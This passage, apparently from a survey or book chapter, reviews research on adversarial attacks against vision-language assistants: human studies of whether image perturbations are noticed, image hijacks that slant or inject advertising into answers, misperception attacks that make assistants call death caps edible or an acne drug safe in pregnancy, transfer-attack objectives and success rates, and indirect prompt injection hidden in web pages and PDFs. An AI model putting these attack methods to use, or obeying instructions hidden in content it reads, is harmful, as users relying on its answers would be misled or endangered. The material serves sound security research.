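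The 42% comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested pictures made with M-Attack-V2, the paper's attack on commercial vision-language models. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The table gives averages over ten groups of participants, with d′ calculated from those averages.

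| Budget | Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that participants accepted 58% of the altered pictures at 16/255 as clean, even though they were looking for changes. But the participants were extremely cautious about flagging pictures, and about 95% of those they flagged had been altered. If the bell-curve assumption holds, someone with the same sensitivity who wrongly flagged 16% of clean pictures would catch about 80% of the altered ones. The perturbation is therefore fairly visible at 16/255 to people who look for it, and much harder to see at 8/255.

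The smaller budget also weakens the attack. Against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 94% of the time at 16/255, 69% at 8/255 and 20% at 4/255.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, all at 16/255. They showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but they told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, these figures would average 50% even if every perturbation were glaring or none were visible. The test therefore ranks the four attacks but doesn't measure how often people detect any of them.

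In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 online participants flagged more than 80% of the bird photographs altered at 8/255, compared with 27.4% in Zhao's study at the same budget. They also flagged most of those altered at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes, at 1/255. The text gives no figure for false alarms, but participants can't have been flagging pictures indiscriminately, because they missed nearly everything at 1/255.

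Several differences in design could explain the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean picture beside one altered at 8/255, so they knew what to look for. The 50 test pictures were ten photographs in five versions each, which let people compare versions, and four out of five pictures were altered. The perturbations also differed, because Redgrave and Czajka attacked ordinary classifiers with full access to their weights. A detection rate at 8/255 in one study or for one attack therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

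### Side-by-side comparisons

A change is easier to find when the original is shown alongside it. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used this design to test perturbations that people can add to their own photographs, meant to stop others from training an image generator to imitate them. For each limit on the size of the perturbation, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of face photographs, each with an original and an altered version. They could answer that the first was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same.

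Participants were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance because there were three possible answers: the first picture, the second or "the same". But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong, and a participant who guessed only between the first and second would average 50%.

The 35% therefore has more than one possible explanation. If participants chose the wrong picture in another 35% of pairs and answered "the same" in the rest, they did not see the perturbation. If they chose the wrong picture in only 5% and answered "the same" in 60%, they were right seven times out of eight when they chose, and the perturbation was visible in many pairs. Xu and colleagues report a z-score of −0.39 as further evidence, but that is essentially the same 35% converted into standard deviations. The changes at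 4/255 are probably hard to see, but the study doesn't establish that people perform at chance.

Dutta and Zhang's patch study has a similar weakness. Its 28 participants each saw 20 pairs of pictures, ten for each kind of patch, and could say that the left picture, the right one, both or neither was adversarial. Every pair contained one adversarial picture, so the study has no false-alarm rate. With the hidden patch, participants were right 4.2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between left and right, because they mostly judged both pictures clean. Some might have done better than chance if forced to choose.

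Even so, this is strong evidence that the patch is hard to notice. All the participants had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial inputs, and they had the original for comparison. But the hidden patch may have been harder to notice because half the pairs contained a much more obvious one, and people who have learned to look for obvious damage may miss subtler changes.

### Recoloured and redrawn pictures

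Some attacks set no limit on how much pixels can change. They recolour a wall or redraw part of a scene, and their designers rely on the result looking natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 online participants. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants did not see the originals beside the altered versions.

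The team screened participants more carefully than the other studies did. Of the 599 people they invited, 104 failed a colour-blindness test, although all had declared normal colour vision. Some probably weren't paying attention. Another 117 failed a check in which they had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main test included six further attention checks. Careless answers push results towards chance, which makes an attack look less noticeable than it is.

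Fazlija and colleagues also used an equivalence test instead of an ordinary significance test. A significance test checks whether two averages differ, and it can miss a real difference if the study is too small. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference is small. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction between the ratings of real and altered pictures. They based this margin on how much the average rating of real pictures varied in simulated samples.

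| Attack | Method | Fooled the model | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Image generator | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
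| ACA | Image generator | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six failed by a wide margin. Even AdvPP, which rarely fooled the model, had a gap more than five times the limit. The attacks' designers may have seen better-looking results, because Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which probably forces larger changes. The study is still good evidence against relying on designers' claims that their changes look natural.

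Ratings of real photographs also varied, averaging about 1.0 in the NCF and DiffAttack studies but only 0.59 in the AdvPP study, where the altered pictures were harder to pick out. People who aren't sure what they're looking for become suspicious of ordinary pictures, so comparing attacks by the ratings of altered pictures alone can be misleading.

Fazlija and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores could replace the participants. They combined eight measures of image quality into one ranking, which placed NCF, the attack people found least convincing, first. Sample size may be one reason, because some of the measures compare whole collections of pictures, and the best known of these, the Fréchet distance, tends to come out too large for small collections. NCF had produced about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP only about 240. But scores for individual pictures did little better.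 Of 15 scores that compare a picture with its original, TOPIQ did best, and even its correlation with people's ratings was rarely above 0.3.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, also rated the pictures. It identified 95.8% of the real photographs as real. For four attacks, it identified 89% to 95% of the altered pictures as altered, but this fell to 61.4% for ACA and only 29.5% for AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect. Rating one attack's pictures this way cost at most about $5, compared with roughly £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o could serve as a cheap first check, since an attack it detects easily is probably visible to people too, but failing to detect an attack is weak evidence that people won't notice it.

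### From the test to ordinary use

Participants in most of these studies are more likely to notice a change than they would be in daily life, because the researchers ask them to look for alterations and often show them examples first. Some participants know the field or have the original in front of them. Fazlija and colleagues also screened out people who are bad at spotting edits, though such people use assistants too.

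The share of altered pictures also matters. When half or four-fifths of the pictures are altered, participants have good reason to flag anything doubtful. If only one picture in a thousand were altered, and people still flagged 42% of altered pictures and 2% of ordinary ones, as in Zhao's test at 16/255, then among 100,000 pictures they would flag 42 altered ones and about 2,000 ordinary ones. Only about 2% of their suspicions would be right, and they would soon learn to ignore those suspicions.

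Other conditions make a test underestimate how often people notice. Paid participants may hurry through dozens of pictures, while a person with money or a reputation at stake may look closely. Each study also measures the chance that one person notices, but thousands may see a picture on social media. If each of 1,000 viewers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing something wrong, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will, and that person can warn the others.

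In an online study, researchers don't control the size or brightness of participants' screens. Enlarging a small test picture makes its noise easier to see, while a small, sharp phone screen can hide it. Websites also often compress pictures, which may remove part of a perturbation or cover it with other distortion.

Low detection rates are more informative than high ones because people notice many more alterations when told to look for them. If machine-learning specialists miss a patch even with the original beside them, ordinary users will probably miss it too. But someone asking an assistant about a bird might not notice an altered photograph, even if study participants who have just seen examples flag 80% of them.

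In audio tests, researchers also have to decide what counts as noticing. Schönherr and colleagues' listeners missed the planted sentence but could still have heard a hiss or crackle. The test therefore shows that the command stayed hidden, but not that the recording sounded normal. To test whether it sounded normal, a researcher could play listeners the original, the altered version and an unlabelled copy of one of them, then ask which one the copy matches.

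### A better test

A better study would measure separately what people notice in ordinary use and what they can see when they try:

1. Use only pictures that have already made the model give the attacker's answer. Otherwise the pictures that pass unnoticed may be the ones that don't work.
2. Recruit people who resemble the model's users, and give them an ordinary task, such as asking an assistant about a news photograph. Don't mention alterations until afterwards.
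3. Show each person one picture, at its normal size and after the usual compression. Half the participants get the altered version and half the original.
4. Ask first whether anything seemed unusual, and only then whether the picture might have been altered. The answers about the original give the false-alarm rate.
5. Tell a separate group what to look for. Show them pairs, and make them choose the altered picture, with no option to answer "the same". Chance is then exactly 50%, and the result shows what an attentive observer can see.
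6. Decide in advance how small a difference counts as unnoticed, and use an equivalence test.

Lin and colleagues came close to the first half of this design in their study of brand-promoting prompts. The design needs many people because each gives only one answer. Suppose 10% of participants find something odd about an unaltered picture, and the alteration has no effect. Researchers would then need roughly 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than five percentage points.

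The observer in a test also has to match the person who would see the altered input in practice. People may see a doctored photograph on social media while scrolling on a phone, but an auditor checking a seller's product pictures may have software, plenty of time and the seller's earlier pictures for comparison.

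## From 2023: pictures that steer an assistant's answer

An assistant that answers questions about pictures gives an attacker more to aim for than a wrong label. Since 2023, researchers have steered such answers in two ways. A perturbation can act like an instruction inside the model, which still recognises the scene but talks about it with the attacker's slant. Or it can make the model mistake the picture for another one, which the model then describes honestly. Hidden instructions have so far worked mainly on small open models, while misperception also works on the commercial assistants that most people use. (An attacker can also put written text into a picture, including text that appears only when software resizes it, but that has more in common with hidden text on a web page.)

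### Pictures that act as instructions

The decoder of a vision-language model receives the question and the picture as one list of numbers. Developers can steer a model by adjusting the question's part of this list directly, a technique called soft prompting. An outsider can't do this by typing, because the text encoder only produces numbers that stand for words. But pixels can change in small steps, so a picture can give the decoder combinations of numbers that no sentence would. An attacker can therefore use gradients to search for a picture that works as a soft prompt.

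Bailey, Ong and colleagues introduced "image hijacks" in 2023. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, in their 2025 work on self-interpreting images, describe two ways of making them. Behaviour matching fixes the text y that the model should output:

minimise −log P(y | x + δ, p), within the budget.

P is the probability the model gives y when it receives the altered picture x + δ and the question p. This works well when y is a fixed string. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that Bailey's team made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time at a budget of 4/255, but did not consistently make it assert a false fact at the same budget. A fixed string also reveals the attack as soon as the user asks something it doesn't answer. In one of the Cornell examples, a user asks what a term in a paper means, and the model replies that the paper is excellent.

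Prompt matching produces more flexible answers. The attacker writes an instruction and looks for a perturbation that has the same effect on the model's scores for the next token:

minimise the difference between scores(x + δ, p) and scores(x, instruction + p), over many questions p.

The answers now fit the question, but the picture can't make the model do anything that it wouldn't do if told in words. The Cornell team removed this limit by using answers from a stronger model:

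1. Have ChatGPT write 100 questions about a picture.
2. Have ChatGPT answer them all while following an instruction, such as to put a positive spin on everything.
3. Use 40% of the questions and answers to compute the perturbation, and keep the rest for testing.

With T, I and D as the text encoder, image encoder and decoder, the objective is

minimise the average over i of loss( D( T(pᵢ) ⊕ I(x + δ) ), yᵢ ), within the budget,

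where yᵢ is ChatGPT's slanted answer to question pᵢ. The answers differ in content and have only their slant in common, so a perturbation that makes all of them likelier has to produce the slant. It should then also work on questions that the attacker didn't foresee.

### The share-price chart

One of the Cornell pictures is the chart of a falling share price described earlier, which was paired with a question about investors' confidence. When shown the unaltered chart, LLaVA answers that confidence could suffer, because a falling price may point to poor results or a general downturn. It suggests buying at the lower price when shown the positive version, and mentions fear and investors selling to limit their losses when shown a negative one. Another version makes it recommend the cryptocurrency scheme Bitconnect, and another makes it add a link chosen by the attacker to an otherwise ordinary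 answer.

In all of these answers, the assistant accepts that the price fell. An honest adviser might have given the positive one, so a user who reads only that answer has no reason to object.

The team tested twelve instructions on 15 other pictures and three open models, with a budget of 32/255. The table shows, for six of the instructions, how often the answers had the property the attacker wanted.

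| Attacker's aim | MiniGPT-4, unaltered picture | Altered | LLaVA, unaltered | Altered | InstructBLIP, unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% | 44% | 13% | 41% | 11% | 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% | 33% | 3% | 5% | 26% | 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% | 45% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% | 38% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 37% |
| Promotes Bitconnect | 0% | 51% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 49% |
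| Includes the link | 0% | 22% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 31% |

LLaVA hardly ever took on a negative tone in the wider test, so the negative chart is an unusually successful example. InstructBLIP's answers became less negative under the attack. The perturbations worked better for advertising, where they even beat a written instruction. InstructBLIP promoted Bitconnect only 1% of the time when told to in words. The team suspects that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some of the underlying language model's ability to follow instructions, and that the perturbation restores it.

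To check whether the answers still made sense, the team asked ChatGPT whether each one was relevant to the question and the original picture. On average, 96% to 98% were, depending on the model. Pictures made with an earlier jailbreaking method at the same budget scored zero. The team reported slant and relevance separately, but most slanted answers must also have been relevant. If 44% of answers are positive and 96% are relevant, at least 40% are both. A relevant answer can still be inaccurate or bad advice.

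The Cornell team had less evidence that people would miss the changes. The altered pictures had an average SSIM of about 0.35, far below the 0.883 that Li and colleagues measured for projected gradient descent at 8/255. The team compared this with an average of about 0.38 for copies they had compressed, blurred, flipped or otherwise transformed. But SSIM compares patches at the same position in both pictures, so flipping a picture greatly lowers its score even though it still looks natural. The team did not test whether people noticed the changes.

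Halving the size of the changes from 32/255 to 16/255 weakened the attack, reducing the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%. JPEG compression of the 32/255 pictures reduced it to 23%. The share for unaltered pictures was 18%. A version of the attack confined to a patch still worked after compression, but anyone could see the patch.

Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 also steered other open models. They raised LLaVA's share of positive answers from 13% to 47%, although the team had saved ten stages of each perturbation and reported the best. The perturbations failed on GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, which answered positively 28% of the time for unaltered pictures and 23% for altered ones.

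### Making a model see something else

To cause misperception, an attacker can ignore the decoder and work only on the embedding. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who published their work on "AI authority laundering" in May 2026, use this objective:

choose x′ to maximise the sum over f in E of cos( f(x′), f(target) ), with no value more than ε from the original.

E is a group of public image encoders, all versions of CLIP, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The target is whatever the attacker wants the model to see. It can be a picture or a phrase, because CLIP embeds both.

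The team call it laundering because an attacker's falsehood reaches the user as the honest judgement of a trusted assistant. They plan each attack by asking what an honest model would say about the target. In one case, someone on the social network X recommends soup made from foraged mushrooms and attaches a photograph of death caps, which are deadly. The team had altered the photograph to move its embedding towards that of the edible oyster mushroom. Grok, the assistant built into X, confirms the advice when another user asks about it.

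The Zurich team used an old method to show how little skill an attacker needs. They ran 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, mostly with a budget of 8/255, and varied the picture slightly at random as they went so that the perturbation would transfer better. They did not use the weights of the six production models they attacked.

In one test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing, the September 11 attacks and Japan's surrender in 1945, and perturbed each one towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, so each figure in the table's second column comes from 40 answers. In another test, they perturbed a photograph of each of ten celebrities towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures.

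| Model | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen celebrity | Failed to name the right celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for celebrities) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
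| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines |

The team give no figures for unaltered photographs to compare with the second column, so it is unclear how often the models would have called those fake. Some models may also have reacted to the noise itself rather than to the phrase hidden in it. The photographs really had been altered, and ChatGPT answered that one of them "appears altered". The team could have tested this by perturbing the same photographs, with the same budget, towards a neutral phrase.

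The celebrity test has no figures for unaltered pictures either. This matters for the last column, because a model that wouldn't have recognised the person anyway counts as fooled. It matters much less for the targeted figures, since a model is very unlikely to mistake an unaltered photograph of Elon Musk for Shakira. Those figures, from 22% to 54%, are the paper's best evidence that an attacker can choose what a commercial model mistakes a picture for.

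The attacks' success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Hardly any of the targeted attacks worked at 4/255, and many more did at 16/255. Attacks between two people of the same gender succeeded more often than others, but ten celebrities are too few to support firm conclusions about such patterns.

The figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because he can test pictures on the model in private and post only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 92% of the time. The attempts would not actually be independent, but testing several pictures and choosing one that works would still help him a lot.

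### Packaging, headlines and products

Text in the picture makes these attacks harder, because current models read it. The team altered a photograph of a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement, then asked whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. GPT 5.4, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Llama each said yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini recognised the drug. But the team had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255 to override the lettering on the box.

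They had similar trouble with screenshots of news articles. When they altered only the photograph, every model relied on the text and the attack failed. When they altered the whole screenshot, including the letters, most models could be misled. One article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him in the text. When asked who the person was, every model except Llama answered Elon Musk in every attempt. These included GPT 5.4 and Claude, which had declined to identify anyone in an earlier article about an arrest. Asking what the text said about the person defeated the attack on the arrest article.

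Perturbed pictures can also mislead shopping assistants. All six models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but when the team perturbed the picture of the $50 watch towards a Rolex, all six recommended the $50 watch instead. An attacker can also damage a competitor. When the team perturbed a picture of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of sweets, with a budget of only 4/255, most of the models switched to recommending a Samsung. In another test, the team put a perturbed picture of a watch made of sweets into a page of Amazon search results. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, recommended that watch as "more premium" than the others. The team selected these single cases, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often.

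Letting the assistant search the web may not correct its mistake. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, so an assistant that had mistaken Trump for Musk would get the same wrong answer from the search.

### What the user might notice

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people notice their perturbations. They limited the size of the change but did nothing else to hide it, and they say its visibility at 8/255 varies considerably from picture to picture. In the visibility studies described earlier, people who were looking for changes of that size flagged from 27% to over 80% of altered pictures. The change to the medicine box, at 32/255, is four times as large, and an attentive user would probably see something wrong with the photograph.

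The models can also detect the noise, but it misleads them anyway. When Claude was shown a computer-generated portrait of a woman beside a copy perturbed so that models would read it as a man, it described two people of different genders. Grok and ChatGPT also mistook such pairs for different people. When the team asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models chose correctly, but they still didn't recognise it as a copy of the original.

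The answer can also reveal the attack. When shown a perturbed image of a box of the painkiller Tylenol and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, Grok wrongly said no, but then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, the drug it had mistaken it for. A user holding a box of Tylenol might well wonder why. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong answer without the explanation. The success rates in the table include wrong answers that contain such clues, so the success rates for covert attacks would be lower.

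The team therefore suggest that assistants explain their reasoning in more detail. They also mention cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it. A signature would expose the altered copy only if the platform or the user checked for one.

### Why misperception transfers better

A hidden instruction has to work through the whole model, so the attacker computes it through the decoder and can exploit how that particular decoder reacts to unusual numbers. Another model's decoder may react quite differently. To make a model misperceive a picture, an attacker only has to change the image encoder's output, which the decoder then processes as usual.

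Encoders that learn from pictures and captions on the web may also interpret an altered picture the same way, because they all learn which visual patterns go with phrases such as "oyster mushroom". Two classifiers, by contrast, may take the same altered panda for different animals. The Zurich team similarly says that misperception attacks act on representations that different models share, whereas earlier studies found that image-based jailbreaks and injected instructions transfer unreliably.

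They illustrate this with a picture that they computed from random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". It shows a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. When asked to make a new image from it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The attack had produced a rough likeness of its target, which other models and even people can recognise. This helps explain why the attack transfers well between models, but it also makes the perturbation harder to hide.

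In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured how much easier it is to disrupt an answer than to plant something in it. They computed pictures designed to make open models output one of seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", whatever the question. A separate network, AnyAttack, turned each picture into faint noise, which they added to ordinary photographs and screenshots, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They compared 6,615 answers to the altered images with the answers to the originals.

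The attack changed 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 answers, or 0.76% of the total, contained anything related to the planted phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would make the attack look about 90 times as effective at planting content as it is.

The 66.4% also combines very different results from four models. Three changed almost all their answers, while the fourth, BLIP-2, changed none and supplied a third of the comparisons. Many of the changes were slight. For one model, every answer counted as changed because the wording differed, but an AI judge found a substantial difference in only 56%. Liu and Lao checked this judge against a second AI model, not against people.

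When part of a planted phrase did get through, it was usually the general meaning. An attack with the phrase "tell me your card number" made a model describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. This fits the idea that concepts transfer more easily than exact words. But the low rate partly reflects the method, because AnyAttack's noise may not preserve a specific phrase. The Cornell perturbations, which were computed directly on the target model, planted advertising in a third to a half of answers. *VisInject* therefore gives good reason to count disruption and planting separately, but it is weaker evidence of what the best hidden instructions could do.

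### Transfer attacks of late 2026

Newer attacks use the same embedding objective and transfer better. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models at 16/255. M-Attack, an earlier method that uses the same three CLIP encoders, reached 36.2%.

Most attacks match only the encoder's final output. Nie and colleagues found that pictures and captions already correspond closely in several layers before that, so they match the target in all of these late layers. They also reward agreement between the surrogates. In simplified form, the objective is

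maximise (average similarity to the target) − λ · (variance of the similarity),

where the average and the variance run over the surrogates and over randomly cropped versions of the picture, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose one perturbation reaches similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 on two surrogates, and another reaches 0.6 on both. The averages are equal, but the second has no variance and so scores higher. It is also more likely to work on a third model.

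The table shows how the success rate depends on the budget for six of the models.

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The attack is thus considerably weaker when the changes are kept small enough to be harder for people to see. It also affects tasks other than describing a picture. On a standard set of questions about pictures, it cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%.

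Nie and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 from these attacks. On GPT-5.5, the attacks succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a lot of it. More reasoning can't correct a mistake about the picture if all of it starts from the same wrong embedding.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried to find out which parts of a picture are worth changing. They covered one part at a time, recorded how an open model's answers changed, and concentrated the attack on the parts that affected the answers most. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, they reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for attacks computed without querying the target model. With 121 queries per picture to the target, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

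These percentages depend on what counts as success. In both studies, the attacked model describes the altered picture and the attacker's target picture, and an AI judge rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues require a score above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accept 0.3. The latter also use a stricter measure, which checks descriptions of the altered picture for three keywords for the target picture. Of GPT-5's descriptions, 88% matched at least one keyword, but only 19% matched all three.

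Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Both teams tested M-Attack, which succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 in the October study and 29.1% of the time on GPT 5.4 in the September one. The October study's looser threshold could explain part of that gap, but on Claude the attack succeeded less often in October (9%) than in September (42.8%). The teams used different model versions and samples of pictures, so the figures are more useful for ranking attacks within one study than for estimating the danger to a given assistant.

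In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study, people agreed with the AI judge on 93.7% of 300 samples about whether the attack had worked. This check did not test whether anyone could see the perturbation.

### When the attacker has the weights

An attacker who knows the model's weights needs much smaller changes. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL, an open model, at five budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. This model's language decoder receives a picture as a grid of tokens, each for a fixed area. Instead of matching one embedding for the whole picture, the attack matches every token with the token at the same position in the target picture:

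maximise the average over positions i of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(target) ).

They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was in the picture and denied that the original object was there. The table gives the results for 469 pairs of pictures.

| Budget | Model confirms the target object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
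| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

Videos were even easier to attack. With a limit of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by at most one step, 35.9% of 128 videos gave a complete replacement. The attacker has to know which frames the model will sample, because the attack alters only those.

The three researchers also tested an attack that trains the picture to produce a particular answer to one question. It did well on that question but often failed on others. Its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, while the token attack's rose to 72%. Changing what the model sees therefore works better across different questions, even when transfer plays no part. Another method, adapted from an attack that only degrades answers, made the model deny the original object in 31% of pictures at 16/255 but almost never made it name the target, so removing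 the right answer was again a separate task from planting a false one.

Even an attack meant to replace the whole picture can leave parts of the original scene in the model's description. When the researchers perturbed a picture of a dog on sunlit stone steps towards a picture of a tabby cat, the model described a cat lying on the steps. A description that gets the surroundings right may be more believable than one that is wrong throughout.

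Some of these changes are tiny, but the researchers tested them under laboratory conditions. They did not test whether the perturbations survive compression or work on other models, and they used a single AI judge to score the answers. In the Zurich celebrity test, where the team computed the perturbations on other models, almost no targeted attack worked at 4/255. An attacker without access to the target's weights will often need larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

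### Whether attackers need subtlety

Critics have long doubted that anyone would bother with attacks like these. Gilmer and colleagues argued this in 2018, and Florian Tramèr, one of the Zurich authors, gave a talk in 2021 that asked whether research on adversarial machine learning matters. Attackers usually have simpler means. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can use a sticker or an unusual input, since the change doesn't need to be invisible. A dishonest seller can lie in the product description. A propagandist can have a language model rewrite real news with a political slant, and the Cornell team cite evidence that some already do. Liu and Lao say that text in the picture or ordinary deception would serve an attacker better than their own attack.

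The Zurich team reply that people's trust in assistants gives attackers a new reason to make subtle changes. A careful reader may check a stranger's false caption by asking an assistant, but if the attacker has altered the picture, the assistant's answer will repeat the lie. This works only if the user notices nothing odd. Training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model is already giving an honest answer based on its misreading of the picture. A filter that looks for instructions doesn't help either, because the picture contains none. The attacker doesn't need to fool everyone, as long as some people buy the product or pass on the story before anyone corrects it.

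The reply is convincing for questions that depend on the picture alone, such as whether a mushroom is edible or who is in a photograph. It is weaker when the assistant has other information. The team's own "perception oracle" shows that no picture will make an honest assistant with access to the news announce the death of someone who is alive. Legible text also makes the attack harder, as does a user who asks a follow-up question. An attacker who controls text as well as pictures, such as a seller, may find it easier and more reliable to write a few sentences for the model than to perturb a picture. The team have shown that subtlety can be useful to an attacker, but not that it is often his best option.

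All the attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers, and neither side of the argument cites a documented attack by anyone else. The Zurich team treat real attacks as a future possibility and suggest that, if they happen, platforms could limit the reach of an assistant's answers or mark them as possibly manipulated. The team reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no response by the time the paper appeared.

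## From 2023: instructions hidden in pages, documents and emails

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker can steer an assistant by writing an instruction in ordinary words in a web page, document or email, without computing a perturbation. People often don't notice the instruction because the model receives a different version of the file from the one they see.

### What the person sees and what the model receives

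A web page contains words and code that controls their appearance. A browser applies that code, but many assistants get the page through a text extractor, a program that pulls out the words and ignores the styling. White words on a white background are invisible in the browser, but the extractor includes them with the rest of the text.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. Saxton planted six instructions for AI assistants in the page, five of them invisible to a person. The program that extracted the page's text dropped two, a comment in the code and an image description, because neither counted as page text. The other four reached the model with nothing to distinguish them from the page's ordinary information, such as the collection days. One was an instruction to say that a subscription, which the page listed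 at £52, was free.

PDF files have a similar gap, because the text that software can search, copy or read aloud doesn't have to match the commands that draw the page.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, catalogued the ways instructions are hidden on the web. About 70% of the instructions they found were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, data meant for search engines, and the headers a server sends with a page. Most of the others were in the page itself but out of sight, usually because the text was close to the background colour, covered by something else, outside the visible area or tiny. Many were hidden in several of these ways at once.

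Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a subtler method to hide instructions in PDFs. A font file links each character's code number to a shape. They changed these links so that a reader saw a harmless copyright notice while the file stored an instruction. A person would have to copy the line into another program to discover the difference.

### Why content can work as a command

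Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant that looks things up also takes in text written by strangers, and compared processing that text to running a stranger's program.

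The comparison fits because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark outside content and train the model not to follow commands in it. But the marks are also tokens in the stream, and only training makes the model treat marked content differently. If the model mistakes a command for a legitimate one, nothing separate from the model blocks it.

People ask assistants to fill in forms, follow recipes and deal with requests in their email, so a model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. It has to judge which ones the user would want it to carry out.

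Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden on a web page could change how Bing Chat behaved when it read the page from the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. They also described how an attacker could email such text to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or add it to a passage that people copy from his website and paste into a chatbot. A short hidden instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They presented demonstrations but no success rates.

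### The sixth algebra problem

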